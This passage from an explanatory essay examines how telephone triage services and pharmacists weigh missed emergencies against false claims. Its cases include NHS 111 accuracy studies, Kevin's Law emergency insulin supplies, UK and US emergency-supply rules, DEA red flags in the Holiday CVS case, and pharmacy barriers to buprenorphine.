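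*Quality of clinical aspects of call handling at Dutch out of hours centres* (Derkx, Rethans and colleagues, 2008) also used simulated patients, who phoned 17 centers across the Netherlands. Staff chose the right level of care in 58% of calls, too low a level in 41% and too high a level in 1%. Test cases built around urgent problems leave little room to err upward, but these centers were clearly not relying on overtriage to keep patients safe.

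Results look better in recorded calls from real patients. *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage conducted by general practitioners* (Graversen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) assessed 1,294 recordings from Danish services. General practitioners undertriaged 7.3% of calls and nurses 3.7%, while nurses overtriaged more often, in 9.1% of calls. Nurse lines say they make this trade, accepting more unnecessary referrals to miss fewer urgent cases. Results elsewhere are worse. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* cites a study in which nurses at general practitioner cooperatives rated 19% of patients too low, and a Belgian study in which physicians judged that telephone operators rated 12% too low and 17% too high.

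The Tokyo figures show how far overtriage can go. Nurses there passed 29,039 calls from the most urgent category to ambulance dispatchers. Hospitals classed 18,662 of these patients (64%) as mild and only 485 (1.7%) as severe or worse, so the line sent about 60 ambulances for each severe case. Sending that many is defensible if missing one severe case is at least 59 times as bad as one needless ambulance trip. Some of the moderate cases probably needed an ambulance too, which would lower that threshold.

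### NHS 111

On England's NHS 111 line, call handlers without clinical training first triage callers using software. A clinician, usually a nurse, then calls back about half of the callers and triages them again.

Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone*, linked 98,946 calls triaged first by a call handler and then by a clinician to hospital records for the next 24 hours. The calls came from three providers in northwest England between April 2019 and October 2020. Handlers judged that 70,428 patients (71%) needed care within two hours, while clinicians judged that 19,984 (20%) did. About 21% of the patients handlers considered urgent went to an emergency department within a day, compared with 46% of those clinicians considered urgent.

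The clinicians were more accurate overall, but the handlers caught more of the sickest patients. Emergency department staff judged 3,003 patients to need immediate or very urgent care. Handlers had said 53% of them needed care within an hour, while clinicians had said only 23% did.

The second triage by clinicians reduced the number of patients rated as needing care within two hours by 50,444, including 2,911 whom hospitals admitted. As a rough estimate, it spared about 16 people an unneeded urgent rating for each admitted patient whose rating it lowered. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how much harm the lower rating did to the admitted patients, many of whom may still have had an appointment within six hours.

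The study's undertriage rate, like the trauma rates, depends on the denominator. Clinicians judged that 1,477 patients didn't need care within six hours, but hospitals admitted them within a day. These patients account for 1.5% of all calls but 18.6% of admissions. Some were probably not gravely ill, since 63% went home within a day. The odds of such undertriage varied about sixteenfold across the middle 95% of clinicians, which suggests that the individual clinician still strongly affects the rating, even with software and a shared protocol.

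Sexton and colleagues could not test NHS 111 as a whole, because their sample left out callers whom handlers sent straight to emergency care or told to look after themselves. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) covered all 3.6 million calls in Yorkshire and the Humber from 2013 to 2017. Of the patients advised to care for themselves or seek primary care, 11% went to an emergency department anyway. According to Sexton and colleagues' summary, emergency staff judged 88% of these patients to have urgent needs, and hospitals admitted 37%. This suggests that NHS 111 missed a meaningful number of emergencies, and that some callers made up for the error by ignoring the advice.

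### Does overtriage fill emergency departments?

Critics argue that *F* is much larger than one patient's wasted evening. An unnecessary referral lengthens the wait for everyone else in the emergency department, including seriously ill people who never phoned a triage line. Emergency departments in England had about 25 million visits in 2019–2020, 5.8% more than the year before, according to *Emergency department staff views of NHS 111 First*.

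A telephone line adds to crowding only if it sends in more people than would have come without it. If it refers 25 of every 100 callers and 40 had been planning to go, it reduces crowding even if most of the 25 didn't need to be there. *Telephone consultation and triage* (Bunn, Byrne and Kendall, 2004) reviewed seven studies that measured emergency visits. Six found no difference, and one study of nurse consultation found an increase. *Ease pediatric emergency department crowding in Switzerland with high-quality telephone triage* is a more recent study of a telephone line for children, whose staff sent 25% of patients to an emergency department and dealt with 54% remotely. But those percentages don't show how many families would otherwise have gone to the hospital.

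So there is little evidence that nurse lines either worsen crowding or relieve it. Overtriage also has less effect because some patients don't follow the advice. In the Yorkshire data, fewer than 70% of the patients NHS 111 referred to an ambulance or an emergency department went to one.

The burden of extra capacity is clearer in trauma care. Davis and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania study suggesting that trauma centers would need five times their capacity to reduce undertriage to 5%, and a national simulation that estimated the necessary increase at 51%. The estimates are far apart, but either increase would take a lot of money and staff from other patients.

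### Do callers learn to exaggerate?

If reporting chest pain brings a doctor sooner, some callers will learn to report it falsely, and nurses may start to doubt everyone who mentions it.

Callers have an incentive to exaggerate, but there seems to be no good evidence on how many do. The nearest research concerns how callers describe their symptoms. *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description* (Gamst-Jensen, Lippert and Egerod, 2017) linked undertriage on a Copenhagen helpline to callers who described their symptoms in unusual ways. These callers would lose the most if nurses became more suspicious, because their accounts already sound less convincing than the textbook description a practiced exaggerator would give.

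Callers also gain little by exaggerating where anyone can walk into an emergency department without a referral. The 11% of Yorkshire patients who went against advice didn't have to persuade a nurse first, and hospital staff assess each arrival again in person. Callers have more reason to exaggerate when the call itself secures something scarce, such as a home visit or an ambulance. Services can limit this by asking about specific signs instead of how bad the caller feels, although a caller who has heard the questions before will know which answers count.

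## Pharmacists who dispense a small emergency supply

When a patient has run out of a prescribed medicine and the pharmacist can't reach the prescriber, the law in many places allows the pharmacist to dispense a limited quantity without a current prescription. This emergency supply is meant to be large enough to prevent harm but too small to be worth lying to get.

The threshold rule shows why a small quantity helps. As an invented example, suppose a patient can get a new prescription in three days, each day without the medicine does 10 units of harm, and each day's supply does 1 unit of harm if the claim is false. For a three-day supply, *F* is 3 and *M* is 30, so the threshold is 3/33, or about 9%. For a 30-day supply, *F* rises to 30 but *M* stays at 30, because a genuine patient can get a new prescription after three days, so the threshold rises to 50%.

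### The death of Kevin Houdeshell

Kevin Houdeshell, a 36-year-old bartender in Ohio, had type 1 diabetes. Without insulin, the body breaks down fat so fast that acids build up in the blood, which can be fatal. On New Year's Eve 2013, a pharmacist refused to renew his expired prescription because his doctor was unavailable to approve it, according to Insulin Nation's *Four Years After Son's Death From DKA, Ohio Couple Still Advocating*. Houdeshell called the doctor himself the next day and spent a long time on hold. He reportedly kept calling from work (Pharmacy Times' *Kevin's Law Makes 72-Hour Supply of More Medication Available to Patients* (2021)). He died in early January 2014, after nearly nine days without insulin.

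Ohio already let pharmacists dispense a 72-hour emergency supply, according to New Carlisle News' *Rep. Koehler Announces Passage of Legislation Ensuring Patient Access to Life-Saving Medication*. That was little help with insulin, which comes in vials and pens that usually last much longer than three days.

Houdeshell also had other options. Insulin Nation's *CNN Reports on a DKA Death* notes that he does not seem to have gone to an emergency room or looked for the insulin that Walmart sells without a prescription. His parents believe that high blood sugar may have impaired his judgment, and he mistook his symptoms for stomach flu. Running out of a medicine can make a patient less able to find help elsewhere, so a pharmacist who refuses a patient may be wrong to assume that *M* is small because other help is available.

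His parents campaigned for a change in the law, and Ohio's governor signed one in December 2015. It let pharmacists dispense up to 30 days' supply of any medicine except controlled drugs, which are legally restricted because people can misuse them. Other states copied the law, often under the name "Kevin's Law." The *Kevin's Law* page from T1International, a charity that campaigns for access to insulin, lists versions in 26 states and similar rules in about 17 more.

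### Kentucky's conditions, one by one

Kentucky has allowed emergency refills since 1983, under conditions set by the Kentucky Board of Pharmacy's *Emergency prescription refills of up to a seventy-two (72) hour supply* (1983). Most of the conditions guard against false alarms, here meaning supplying someone who doesn't need the medicine or shouldn't have it, and some also guard against missed emergencies.

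Pharmacists can dispense an emergency supply only when they can't "readily" get the prescriber's approval. They must check with the prescriber when that is quick, which guards against false alarms. But they don't have to keep phoning a closed office while the patient goes without medication, so real emergencies are less likely to be missed.

The request must be for a refill of an earlier prescription. This stops a stranger from inventing an illness and an honest patient from asking for the wrong drug. If the patient uses the same pharmacy each time, the prescription is already on its computer, so checking takes seconds. The pharmacist then has to take on trust only that the patient has run out.

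The medicine can't be a controlled drug. This reduces false alarms by excluding the medicines people are most likely to lie to get, which have their own emergency procedures. It also causes some missed emergencies, since suddenly stopping certain sedatives or epilepsy drugs can bring on seizures. Rhode Island's statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Emergency prescription refill* (2024), excludes only drugs in Schedule II, the most tightly restricted group that doctors can prescribe.

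The medicine must be essential to life or to continuing treatment of a chronic condition, and the pharmacist must judge that an interruption could harm the patient. These conditions restrict emergency supplies to cases where *M* is large enough to justify some false alarms, but they don't help to detect lies. The threshold for harm is fairly low, because "undesirable health consequences" are enough.

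The pharmacist may dispense a single emergency supply of up to 72 hours. The quantity limit reduces the harm of each false alarm, and the limit of one refill stops patients from relying on emergency supplies regularly.

The pharmacist must record the date, the quantity and their own name or initials. The record mainly guards against repeated false alarms, because the next pharmacist to open it can see that the patient has already had an emergency supply. It also makes the pharmacist accountable, since breaking any part of the rule counts as unprofessional conduct.

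Finally, the prescriber must authorize any further treatment. Rhode Island also requires the pharmacist to notify the prescriber within a reasonable time. The prescriber may know something the pharmacist didn't, such as that the patient had stopped taking the medicine because of side effects, though by then the patient will already have a few tablets.

### The packaging problem

Pharmacists can count out three days of tablets, but a strict 72-hour limit is hard to apply to medicines that come in packages they can't easily divide. Pharmacy Times gives the example of Trelegy Ellipta, an inhaler for chronic lung disease that contains 30 daily doses. To dispense a 72-hour supply, a pharmacist would have to fire 27 doses into the air. With insulin, the pharmacist would have to remove and discard much of what is in the vial or pen.

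RT Magazine, which covers respiratory care, reports that Kentucky pharmacists could not provide a vial of insulin as an emergency refill before the state passed its version of Kevin's Law. The state's rule now lets them dispense one standard package for insulin therapy or chronic respiratory disease, even if the package lasts more than 72 hours.

This exception loosens the limit for medicines that few people would lie to get. Suppose a day's worth of insulin does only 0.1 units of harm if the claim is false, a tenth of the figure in the earlier example. A 30-day package then has an *F* of 3, and the threshold is about 9%, the same as for three days of the other medicine.

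### 72 hours, 30 days or 90 days

US limits depend mostly on how long lawmakers expect the prescriber to be unreachable. The Florida Senate's *Emergency prescription refill* (2024) sets three limits. A pharmacist may ordinarily dispense a one-time supply of up to 72 hours of a medicine. Patients with diabetes can get emergency refills of insulin and supplies up to three times a year, but not consecutively. If the governor declares a state of emergency, pharmacists in the affected area may dispense up to a 30-day supply of most medicines but must then notify the prescriber.

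An older review of state laws by Healthcare Ready, a nonprofit that works on medical supplies in disasters, found that North Carolina let pharmacists dispense up to a 90-day supply when medical services were interrupted. It also cites a health care team that worked after Hurricane Katrina and found 14-day supplies too short for displaced people.

A 72-hour supply is enough for an ordinary weekend but not for a long one. A patient who runs out at 6 p.m. on Friday, when the doctor's office is closed until 9 a.m. on Tuesday, needs an 87-hour supply. If the office then takes a day to process the request, the patient needs more than four days' supply. Ohio's 30-day limit covers nearly any closure, but someone making a false claim can get ten times as much medication as under a 72-hour limit.

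### The UK rules

*The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* set separate rules in the UK for requests from prescribers and requests from patients. Under regulation 224, a doctor or other prescriber who can't provide a prescription immediately because of an emergency can ask a pharmacist to supply the medicine. The pharmacist must be satisfied that the request comes from a prescriber, who must promise to provide a prescription within 72 hours. The regulation sets no limit on quantity. The pharmacist can follow the prescriber's directions because the prescriber vouches for the patient and is accountable for the decision.

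Regulation 225 covers patients who ask for themselves. The pharmacist must interview the patient and be satisfied that the need is immediate, that getting a prescription would take too long, that a prescriber has prescribed the medicine for this patient before, and that the dose is appropriate. The label must include the words "Emergency Supply". The regulation also sets limits that depend on the type of medicine.

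| Medicine | Most the pharmacist may supply |
|---|---|
| Packaged insulin, asthma aerosols, ointments and creams | The smallest pack available |
| Oral contraceptives | One full treatment cycle |
| Liquid antibiotics taken by mouth | The smallest quantity that gives a full course |
| Controlled drugs in Schedules 4 and 5 | Five days |
| Most other prescription medicines | 30 days |

The limit is tightest for controlled drugs, where a false claim does the most harm. Pharmacists cannot supply drugs in the stricter schedules, except phenobarbital for epilepsy. For contraceptives and antibiotics, lawmakers evidently worried more about supplying too little, because half a course of an antibiotic may not cure the infection.

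These are maximums, and pharmacists should often give less. The Royal Pharmaceutical Society's *Medicines, Ethics and Practice* (2025) advises them to supply a reasonable quantity that lasts until the patient can see a prescriber. It also tells them to check the patient's medical record for duplicate supplies and to ask the patient about them, because the record may not show sales by an online pharmacy. Pharmacists in England can also partly check a patient's claim to have run out. Community Pharmacy Greater Manchester's *Focus on Pharmacy First Service* (2025) tells them to look up the date of the last prescription, which helps them work out whether the patient should still have some left.

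### How often patients use it

Emergency supply is now a routine part of the National Health Service (NHS). In England, NHS 111 and urgent care providers can refer patients to a pharmacy for an emergency supply under the Pharmacy First scheme. The pharmacist must normally check the patient's medical record, and must notify the patient's general practice by the next working day. The NHS pays £15 for each consultation, according to Community Pharmacy England's *Pharmacy First service* (2023, updated November 2026).

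English pharmacies provided 1,679,848 of these consultations between January 2024 and April 2025, or about 110,000 a month, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Boots delivers more than 1 million Pharmacy First consultations*. A similar service in Scotland lets pharmacists supply up to one full prescribing cycle. Public Health Scotland reports that 626,462 people, or 11% of the population, used it at least once in the year to March 2026, up 26% from four years earlier.

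Most of these requests are probably genuine and have ordinary causes. Morecroft, Mackridge and colleagues (2015), in *Emergency supply of prescription-only medicines to patients by community pharmacists*, audited requests for 526 medicines at 22 pharmacies in northwest England. In 69% of cases, the patient had forgotten to order more. Nine of the 26 pharmacists they interviewed complained that some patients abused the system, by which they meant failing to manage their medicines, not inventing a need. Limiting the quantity supplied does little about forgetfulness, and better reminders or AI systems that renew routine prescriptions might help more. The audit did not routinely record refused requests, so it can't be used to estimate how many people lied.

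Estimates of how many patients would go without medicine if they couldn't get an emergency supply vary widely. Nazar, Nazar and colleagues, in *Summative service and stakeholder evaluation of an NHS-funded community Pharmacy Emergency Repeat*, studied 2,485 patients who came to pharmacies in northeast England outside office hours. Without the service, 50% would have missed their medicine until they saw their doctor, and 46% would have used another service, at an estimated 37 times the cost to the NHS. In a later national pilot, just under one in four patients would have gone without, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Urgent medicine pharmacy service prevents a quarter of patients from going without*. Patients in the pilot had already called NHS 111, so they may have been more determined to find help somewhere. Neither figure measures how many patients would have been harmed, and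 many people can safely miss a few doses.

### Pharmacists who refuse although the law allows it

Emergency supply laws generally permit pharmacists to help but don't require them to. The Kentucky, Florida and Rhode Island rules all use the word "may". A pharmacist breaks the rule by supplying too much, but not by turning away a patient like Houdeshell.

Some pharmacists use that freedom to refuse. Training Matters' *Emergency supplies of medicines* describes research in southeast England in which 29% of pharmacists said they would be unlikely to make an emergency supply of a repeat medicine even if the request met every legal requirement. Outside office hours, they would probably tell the patient to call NHS 111 or go to a walk-in center. That survey predates Pharmacy First, under which NHS 111 would refer many of those patients back to a pharmacy. Community Pharmacy Greater Manchester now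 tells pharmacists who refuse a supply not to send the patient to NHS 111.

Pharmacists may refuse a request for reasons other than suspecting a lie. Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners, reports that a quarter of cases in the national pilot (18,528) ended without a supply, most commonly because the pharmacist saw no urgent clinical need. In terms of the threshold rule, pharmacists who gave that reason thought that *M* was too small, rather than that *p* was too low.

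Trust also affects whether pharmacists dispense an emergency supply. Abukres, Hoti and Hughes (2016), in *Avoiding Treatment Interruptions*, surveyed 385 Australian pharmacists, who said they were more likely to supply customers without a valid prescription if they were regulars. That is reasonable, since a pharmacist knows a regular customer's history and will see them again. But it disadvantages travelers, who are especially likely to be far from their own doctor.

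Pharmacists may also worry about being blamed. The Pharmaceutical Society of Ireland, the country's pharmacy regulator, warns them in its *Advice on Emergency Supply* to consider their own liability when they supply a medicine without an original prescription. Some general practitioners told Morecroft and colleagues that refusing is also risky, because it could look like negligence if the patient then fell ill.

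In the United States, some pharmacists may not know the law. T1International considers the rules underused because pharmacists and patients are often unaware of them. Houdeshell's family has asked Ohio to make training on the law mandatory, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Representative Manning Testifies for Kevin's Law 2.0*. A patient who knows the rule could point it out to the pharmacist, but someone already ill from lack of insulin would find it hard to argue.

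### Are the limits arbitrary?

No clinical principle makes 72 hours the right amount, and the limits on repeat supplies are even harder to defend. Ohio's 2015 law allowed one emergency supply every 12 months, according to 10TV, a local television station. A patient with type 1 diabetes who ran out of insulin in January and again in November would be in just as much danger the second time. Houdeshell's family said the law did not go far enough, and Ohio has since passed a second law.

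Defenders can reply that any fixed limit will be wrong for some patients but still makes it easier for pharmacists to say yes. A pharmacist who knows that a liar can get at most three days of blood pressure tablets has little reason to interrogate anyone. If the law left the quantity entirely to pharmacists, cautious ones might give nothing, and strangers would probably be refused most often.

This is a good argument for having a limit but a weak one for setting it at 72 hours. There seems to be no good study of whether 30-day limits attract more false claims than 72-hour limits, and a large increase seems unlikely for medicines that have little appeal to people who aren't ill. The UK's approach looks better for these medicines, because a 30-day maximum covers long closures and pharmacists are expected, under professional guidance, to give only what the patient needs. But it requires more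 judgment, so patients may get different answers at different pharmacies.

Pharmacists should treat repeated requests as a reason to look closer, not to refuse automatically. Community Pharmacy Greater Manchester lists frequent requests, inconsistent stories about lost medicines and visits to several pharmacies as signs that may call for further assessment. It tells pharmacists to weigh the risk of misuse against the risk of leaving the patient without the medicine. A third request in two months may well justify refusing an opioid painkiller, but if the request is for insulin, the pharmacist should probably still supply it and tell the patient's doctor about the repeated requests.

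## Pharmacists who must resolve doubts before dispensing controlled drugs

Emergency supply rules leave out most of the drugs people are most likely to misuse. For these drugs, US regulators expect pharmacists to resolve any serious doubt about a prescription before dispensing it, even if the patient says the need is urgent.

One reason is that people who want to resell opioids can claim urgency as easily as patients in real pain can, so a claim of urgency is weak evidence either way. *F* is also large, because the tablets may feed an addiction or kill someone, and their street price attracts false claims.

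Urgency still matters because, if the patient is telling the truth, waiting does more harm when the need is urgent. Under the earlier formula, a pharmacist should skip a perfect check only if *p* is above *F*/(*F* + *D*). If we invent values of 40 for *F* and 10 for *D*, the pharmacist must be more than 80% sure the request is genuine. If the pain is so bad that *D* is also 40, the threshold falls to 50%. US law allows some exceptions for such cases, but only if a prescriber vouches for the emergency.

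### Corresponding responsibility

The duty comes from a federal regulation, *Purpose of issue of prescription* (eCFR, 21 CFR 1306.04(a)). A prescription for a controlled drug is valid only if a practitioner issues it for a legitimate medical purpose and in the usual course of professional practice. The prescriber is responsible for proper prescribing, but the pharmacist who fills the prescription has a "corresponding responsibility". Anyone who knowingly fills an invalid prescription can face penalties, as can the person who wrote it.

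A pharmacist therefore has to judge the doctor as well as the patient. An earlier prescription for blood pressure tablets is good evidence that a patient asking for an emergency supply needs them. But a genuine prescription for oxycodone, a strong opioid painkiller, may still come from a "pill mill", a practice that sells prescriptions to people with no medical need.

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which registers pharmacies and prescribers to handle controlled drugs, can hold pharmacists responsible for filling an invalid prescription even if they did not know it was invalid. David Brushwood explains in *DEA imposes new responsibility to document resolution of "red flags"* that pharmacists are responsible if they "knew or had reason to know" of the problem. To prove that they had reason to know, the agency uses unresolved red flags, which are warning signs the pharmacist should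 have cleared up before dispensing.

### Red flags and how pharmacists resolve them

According to Brushwood, DEA has never used the phrase "red flags" in a regulation, so pharmacists learn what counts as one mainly from the agency's decisions and lawsuits. The table lists some that DEA has cited, each with a possible innocent explanation and a way to look into it.

| Red flag | Possible innocent explanation | What might help settle it |
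|---|---|---|
| The patient pays cash | No insurance | The patient's record of other prescriptions |
| The patient lives far from the doctor or pharmacy | A distant specialist, or a recent move | Identification and a call to the doctor |
| The patient repeatedly asks for refills early | Travel, or a change of dose | A call to the doctor |
| The patient has prescriptions for an opioid, an anti-anxiety drug and a muscle relaxant | Several conditions | A call about the diagnosis and treatment plan |
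| Many patients bring the same prescription from one doctor | A clinic that treats one condition | The pharmacy's records for that doctor |

Pharmacists can look up the patient in a state database called a prescription drug monitoring program, which records the controlled drugs that pharmacies have dispensed to each person. The database can show that a patient collected the same opioid last week on another doctor's prescription. But it can't show whether the patient is in pain, and someone who gets every prescription from one corrupt doctor may have a record that looks normal.

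The pharmacist can also call the prescriber, ideally to ask why the patient needs this drug at this dose, and should then write down the answer. Without a note, an inspector a year later can't tell whether the pharmacist resolved the doubt or ignored it.

Pharmacy professor Paul Doering, the government's expert in DEA's *Holiday CVS* decision (2012), pointed out that calling the doctor to verify a prescription is useless if the doctor is part of the scheme. An honest doctor and a corrupt one will both confirm the prescription, so the confirmation hardly changes the odds that it is legitimate. The decision also quotes a 1979 appeals court ruling that a prescriber's verification is evidence in the pharmacist's favor but "not an insurance policy".

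Doering testified that suspicion grows with the number of red flags. That is right, but flags that tend to occur together are easy to overcount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 100 opioid prescriptions is improper, and that each of three red flags appears with 60% of improper prescriptions and 10% of proper ones. Each flag multiplies the odds by six, so three independent flags raise the chance that a prescription is improper from 1% to 69%. But a patient without insurance may raise two flags at once, by paying cash and by traveling a long way to the one clinic she can afford. If cash and distance always go together, the three flags count as two, and the chance is 27%.

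### Emergency orders by telephone

Schedule II drugs, which include oxycodone and morphine, normally require a written or electronic prescription. A federal rule, 21 CFR 1306.11(d), lets a prescriber order these drugs by telephone in an emergency.

Under eCFR's *Definition of emergency situation*, the prescriber must determine that the patient needs the drug immediately, that no appropriate alternative is available, and that there is no reasonable way to provide a written prescription first. Electronic prescribing has probably made the last condition harder to meet, since a doctor who can phone a pharmacy can often send a prescription too.

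The prescriber may order only enough to treat the patient during the emergency, according to the Texas State Board of Pharmacy's *2017 Emergency Dispensing of Schedule II Medications* (2017). The pharmacist immediately writes down everything a normal prescription would contain except the prescriber's signature.

A pharmacist who doesn't know the prescriber must make a reasonable effort to confirm that the order came from a registered practitioner. One way is to call the prescriber back at the number listed in the telephone directory. This prevents the simplest fraud, in which a friend of the patient pretends to be a doctor and leaves his own number.

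The prescriber then has seven days to provide a signed prescription, which can be paper or electronic according to the text LegalFix reproduces. States can be stricter, and the South Carolina Department of Public Health allows only 72 hours. If none arrives, the pharmacist must report the prescriber to DEA. A pharmacist who doesn't do so loses the legal authority under which they dispensed the drug without a prescription.

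The exception postpones only the signed prescription, which is the best proof that the order was real. The pharmacist must still make all the other checks and be satisfied that the order has a legitimate medical purpose. If the order was false, the later paperwork can't recover the tablets, but it exposes the fraud within days and limits how often the fraud can work.

The exception doesn't help a patient who can't reach a doctor. If a traveler runs out of insulin on a Saturday evening, the doctor's office being closed is a reason for the pharmacist to supply some. If a cancer patient runs out of oxycodone that same evening and no prescriber answers the phone, the pharmacist can't supply any, and the patient may have to go to an emergency department.

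### The Holiday CVS decision

The best-known case on red flags concerned two CVS pharmacies in Sanford, Florida. Customers from Kentucky and Tennessee got oxycodone prescriptions from doctors in South Florida and filled them in Sanford, some 200 miles away. Many paid cash. On some days several people came in with nearly identical prescriptions from the same doctor, and a few of them shared a surname and address.

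DEA revoked both pharmacies' registrations in 2012. It applied a three-part test: the pharmacy dispensed a controlled drug, the pharmacist recognized or should have recognized a red flag by the time of dispensing, and nobody had conclusively resolved it. The agency also accepted Doering's view that some combinations of red flags cannot be resolved, so no phone call or note could have made the prescriptions lawful to fill.

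The pharmacies objected that Doering had found unresolvable red flags on only about 50 of more than 25,000 prescriptions. That would be a weak case if the 50 were random, honest mistakes, but the pharmacies had also filled 45 prescriptions from a doctor after DEA revoked his registration. The staff's statements to investigators were also damaging. One pharmacist in charge did not find it suspicious that customers used street slang to ask for a particular oxycodone tablet.

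The pharmacist in charge of the other store had noticed the problem. Each morning she set a limit on how many oxycodone prescriptions the store would fill, and once it reached the limit, staff told customers that the drug was out of stock. She told an investigator that she needed to keep some for her "real pain patients". She replied "I know" when the investigator suggested that the others might be selling their pills.

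Her quota was a poor substitute for judging each prescription. It capped the total supplied to people who might be lying, but it favored whoever arrived first, and customers had learned to come in at 8:02 a.m. She could lie to a genuine patient who arrived at noon and turn them away without giving them a chance to answer her doubts.

She argued that she had no training in diagnosis and should be able to trust a licensed doctor. That defense is reasonable for one unusual prescription, but it is much weaker when a doctor gives nearly every patient the same drugs for the same complaint, because a pharmacist can notice that pattern without diagnosing anybody.

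### *Ruan* and the cases against the chains

In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), which concerned two convicted doctors, the Supreme Court made it harder to convict doctors and pharmacists of unlawfully supplying controlled drugs. The court held that once defendants produce evidence that they were authorized to supply such drugs, prosecutors must prove that they knowingly or intentionally acted in an unauthorized way. An honest mistake is therefore a defense, although a jury may doubt that a very unreasonable mistake was honest.

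The ruling interprets a criminal statute, so it gives pharmacists less protection when the DEA tries to revoke a registration. A pharmacist who fills an invalid prescription in good faith has less reason to fear prison than before 2022, but the pharmacy can still lose its right to dispense controlled drugs because its staff had reason to know the prescription was invalid.

The federal government has also sued the largest pharmacy chains for money, and its three main cases have all ended in settlements. Walgreens agreed in April 2025 to pay $300 million, plus $50 million if the company changed hands before fiscal year 2032, according to the Justice Department's *Walgreens Agrees to Pay Up to $350 Million*. Walmart settled for $50 million in August 2026, and a court then closed the case (Mealey's, *Walmart Agrees To Pay $50M To End Alleged CSA Violations*, 2026). CVS settled for $315 million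 in October 2026.

In these cases the government accused the companies of making it harder for their pharmacists to check prescriptions. Walgreens allegedly pressed pharmacists to work fast, withheld its data on prescribers and stopped them from warning one another about suspicious prescribers. Walmart's pharmacists sent head office thousands of forms explaining why they had refused to fill prescriptions. According to DEA's *Walmart Agrees to Pay $50 Million for Illegally Filling Unlawful Opioid Prescriptions* (2026), a compliance director wrote in an email that "driving sales" was a better use of managers' time than analyzing those forms.

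If that is true, Walmart failed to use its best evidence, the refusals by its own pharmacists. A company can conclude more about a doctor from refusals at 30 stores than one pharmacist can from two odd prescriptions. The settlement requires Walmart to monitor dispensing patterns, evaluate suspect prescribers, and run a hotline for staff and patients. CVS accepted similar duties, according to Claims Journal's *CVS Settles Justice Department Case Over Opioid Prescriptions for $315 Million* (2026). Walgreens must also check that its pharmacies have enough staff to comply with the law.

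None of the settlements includes a finding of liability, and CVS denies wrongdoing. In 2024 it said the government was holding pharmacists to "vague, undefined, and ever-changing standards of practice" (Associated Press' *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case* (2026)). It also argued that every prescription in question was for an approved opioid and came from a practitioner (Fortune, 2024). The second argument fails if pharmacists have a responsibility of their own, but the complaint about vagueness is fair. Because the cases settled, no court has decided how much doubt these companies' pharmacists could lawfully tolerate.

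### Patients turned away

Patients and clinicians object that vague rules and large penalties lead pharmacists to refuse legitimate prescriptions. Much of the evidence concerns buprenorphine, a controlled drug that treats opioid addiction by preventing withdrawal and reducing cravings. A patient who misses doses may go back to street opioids, so *M* is large. *F* is probably smaller than for oxycodone, because buprenorphine is less likely to stop someone's breathing, though some people resell it.

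Researchers can measure access by posing as patients. *Rural community pharmacist willingness to dispense Suboxone®* (Trull, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports that telephone audits have found limits on buprenorphine dispensing, especially at independent and rural pharmacies. Trull, Major and colleagues used the same approach in southern Appalachia. *Barriers to Buprenorphine Dispensing by Medicaid-Participating Community Retail Pharmacies* cites earlier studies suggesting that the drug may not be fully accessible in up to 30% of pharmacies.

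Patients describe similar trouble. In the survey in *Pharmacy Barriers to Receiving Buprenorphine Among Patients Undergoing Telemedicine Addiction Treatment*, 27.5% reported a problem filling a prescription, and 31.9% reported missing doses because of a barrier at the pharmacy. These figures rely on patients' memories, and telemedicine patients may have more trouble than others because their prescribers are often far away.

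Access has improved since the earlier audits. *Buprenorphine Dispensed by Pharmacies and Administered in Emergency Departments* counts a pharmacy as offering the drug if it dispensed at least one prescription in every month it was open that year. Between 2019 and 2025, the share of pharmacies offering it rose from 64.8% to 72.4% in urban counties and from 64.9% to 80.0% in rural ones. A pharmacy can fail this test because nobody asked for the drug one month, so the remaining 20–28% did not all refuse patients.

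It is also unclear how much fear of the DEA contributes. The study of Medicaid pharmacies found that 80.4% of those that dispensed opioids to Medicaid patients in 2019 also dispensed buprenorphine. A similar share dispensed varenicline, a drug for quitting smoking that attracts much less stigma and regulatory attention. If suspicion were the main barrier, pharmacies should have been much more willing to dispense varenicline than buprenorphine.

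But some pharmacists do blame the rules. *Leveraging pharmacy partnerships and Grant funding to improve access to medications* describes a treatment project that looked for pharmacies to work with. Seven declined because they had reached a supposed limit on buprenorphine, and six because the prescriber was not local. Two of those six mentioned concerns about the DEA.

The limits often come from wholesale distributors, which monitor pharmacies' orders for signs of diversion and may cut them off without warning. Some pharmacists respond by rationing. A Texas pharmacist quoted in *Addressing wholesale distributor barriers to buprenorphine access* described restricting out-of-town prescriptions to keep enough medicine for regular customers with cancer. This protects some pain patients at the expense of people from out of town, including others in pain. There seem to be fewer good figures on how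 often pharmacies turn away pain patients.

Red flags designed to catch pill mills also work badly for addiction treatment. A good addiction clinic may prescribe buprenorphine to almost everyone it treats, so identical prescriptions from one doctor are weak evidence of fraud. Patients who use telemedicine because no local doctor treats addiction will nearly always have a distant prescriber. A pharmacist who applies the usual red flags mechanically will therefore suspect the patients telemedicine is meant to reach.

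Regulators can reply that the law requires pharmacists to resolve red flags, and that many can be resolved with just a phone call or an identity check. Federal law sets no cap on how much buprenorphine a pharmacy may dispense, and in training slides the DEA tells practitioners that it does not define or regulate medical practice. Lax dispensing also caused serious harm. A DEA investigator in the Holiday CVS case testified that oxycodone overdose deaths rose 345% between 2005 and 2010.

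This is a strong defense of checking suspicious oxycodone prescriptions, but it doesn't answer the complaint about incentives. A pharmacy can lose its registration for filling a bad prescription, while a patient it wrongly refuses will usually leave. So pharmacists who want to stay out of trouble will refuse some prescriptions they could have cleared up with a call.

Rules specific to buprenorphine could reduce wrongful refusals without relaxing checks on oxycodone. San Francisco now requires pharmacies to stock a minimum amount of the drug. The telemedicine study also suggests exempting buprenorphine from federal reports of suspicious orders and from the ordering limits in opioid settlements. Pharmacists would still have to check each prescription, but they would be less likely to run out of buprenorphine or fear that ordering more would look suspicious.

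## Naloxone given without questions

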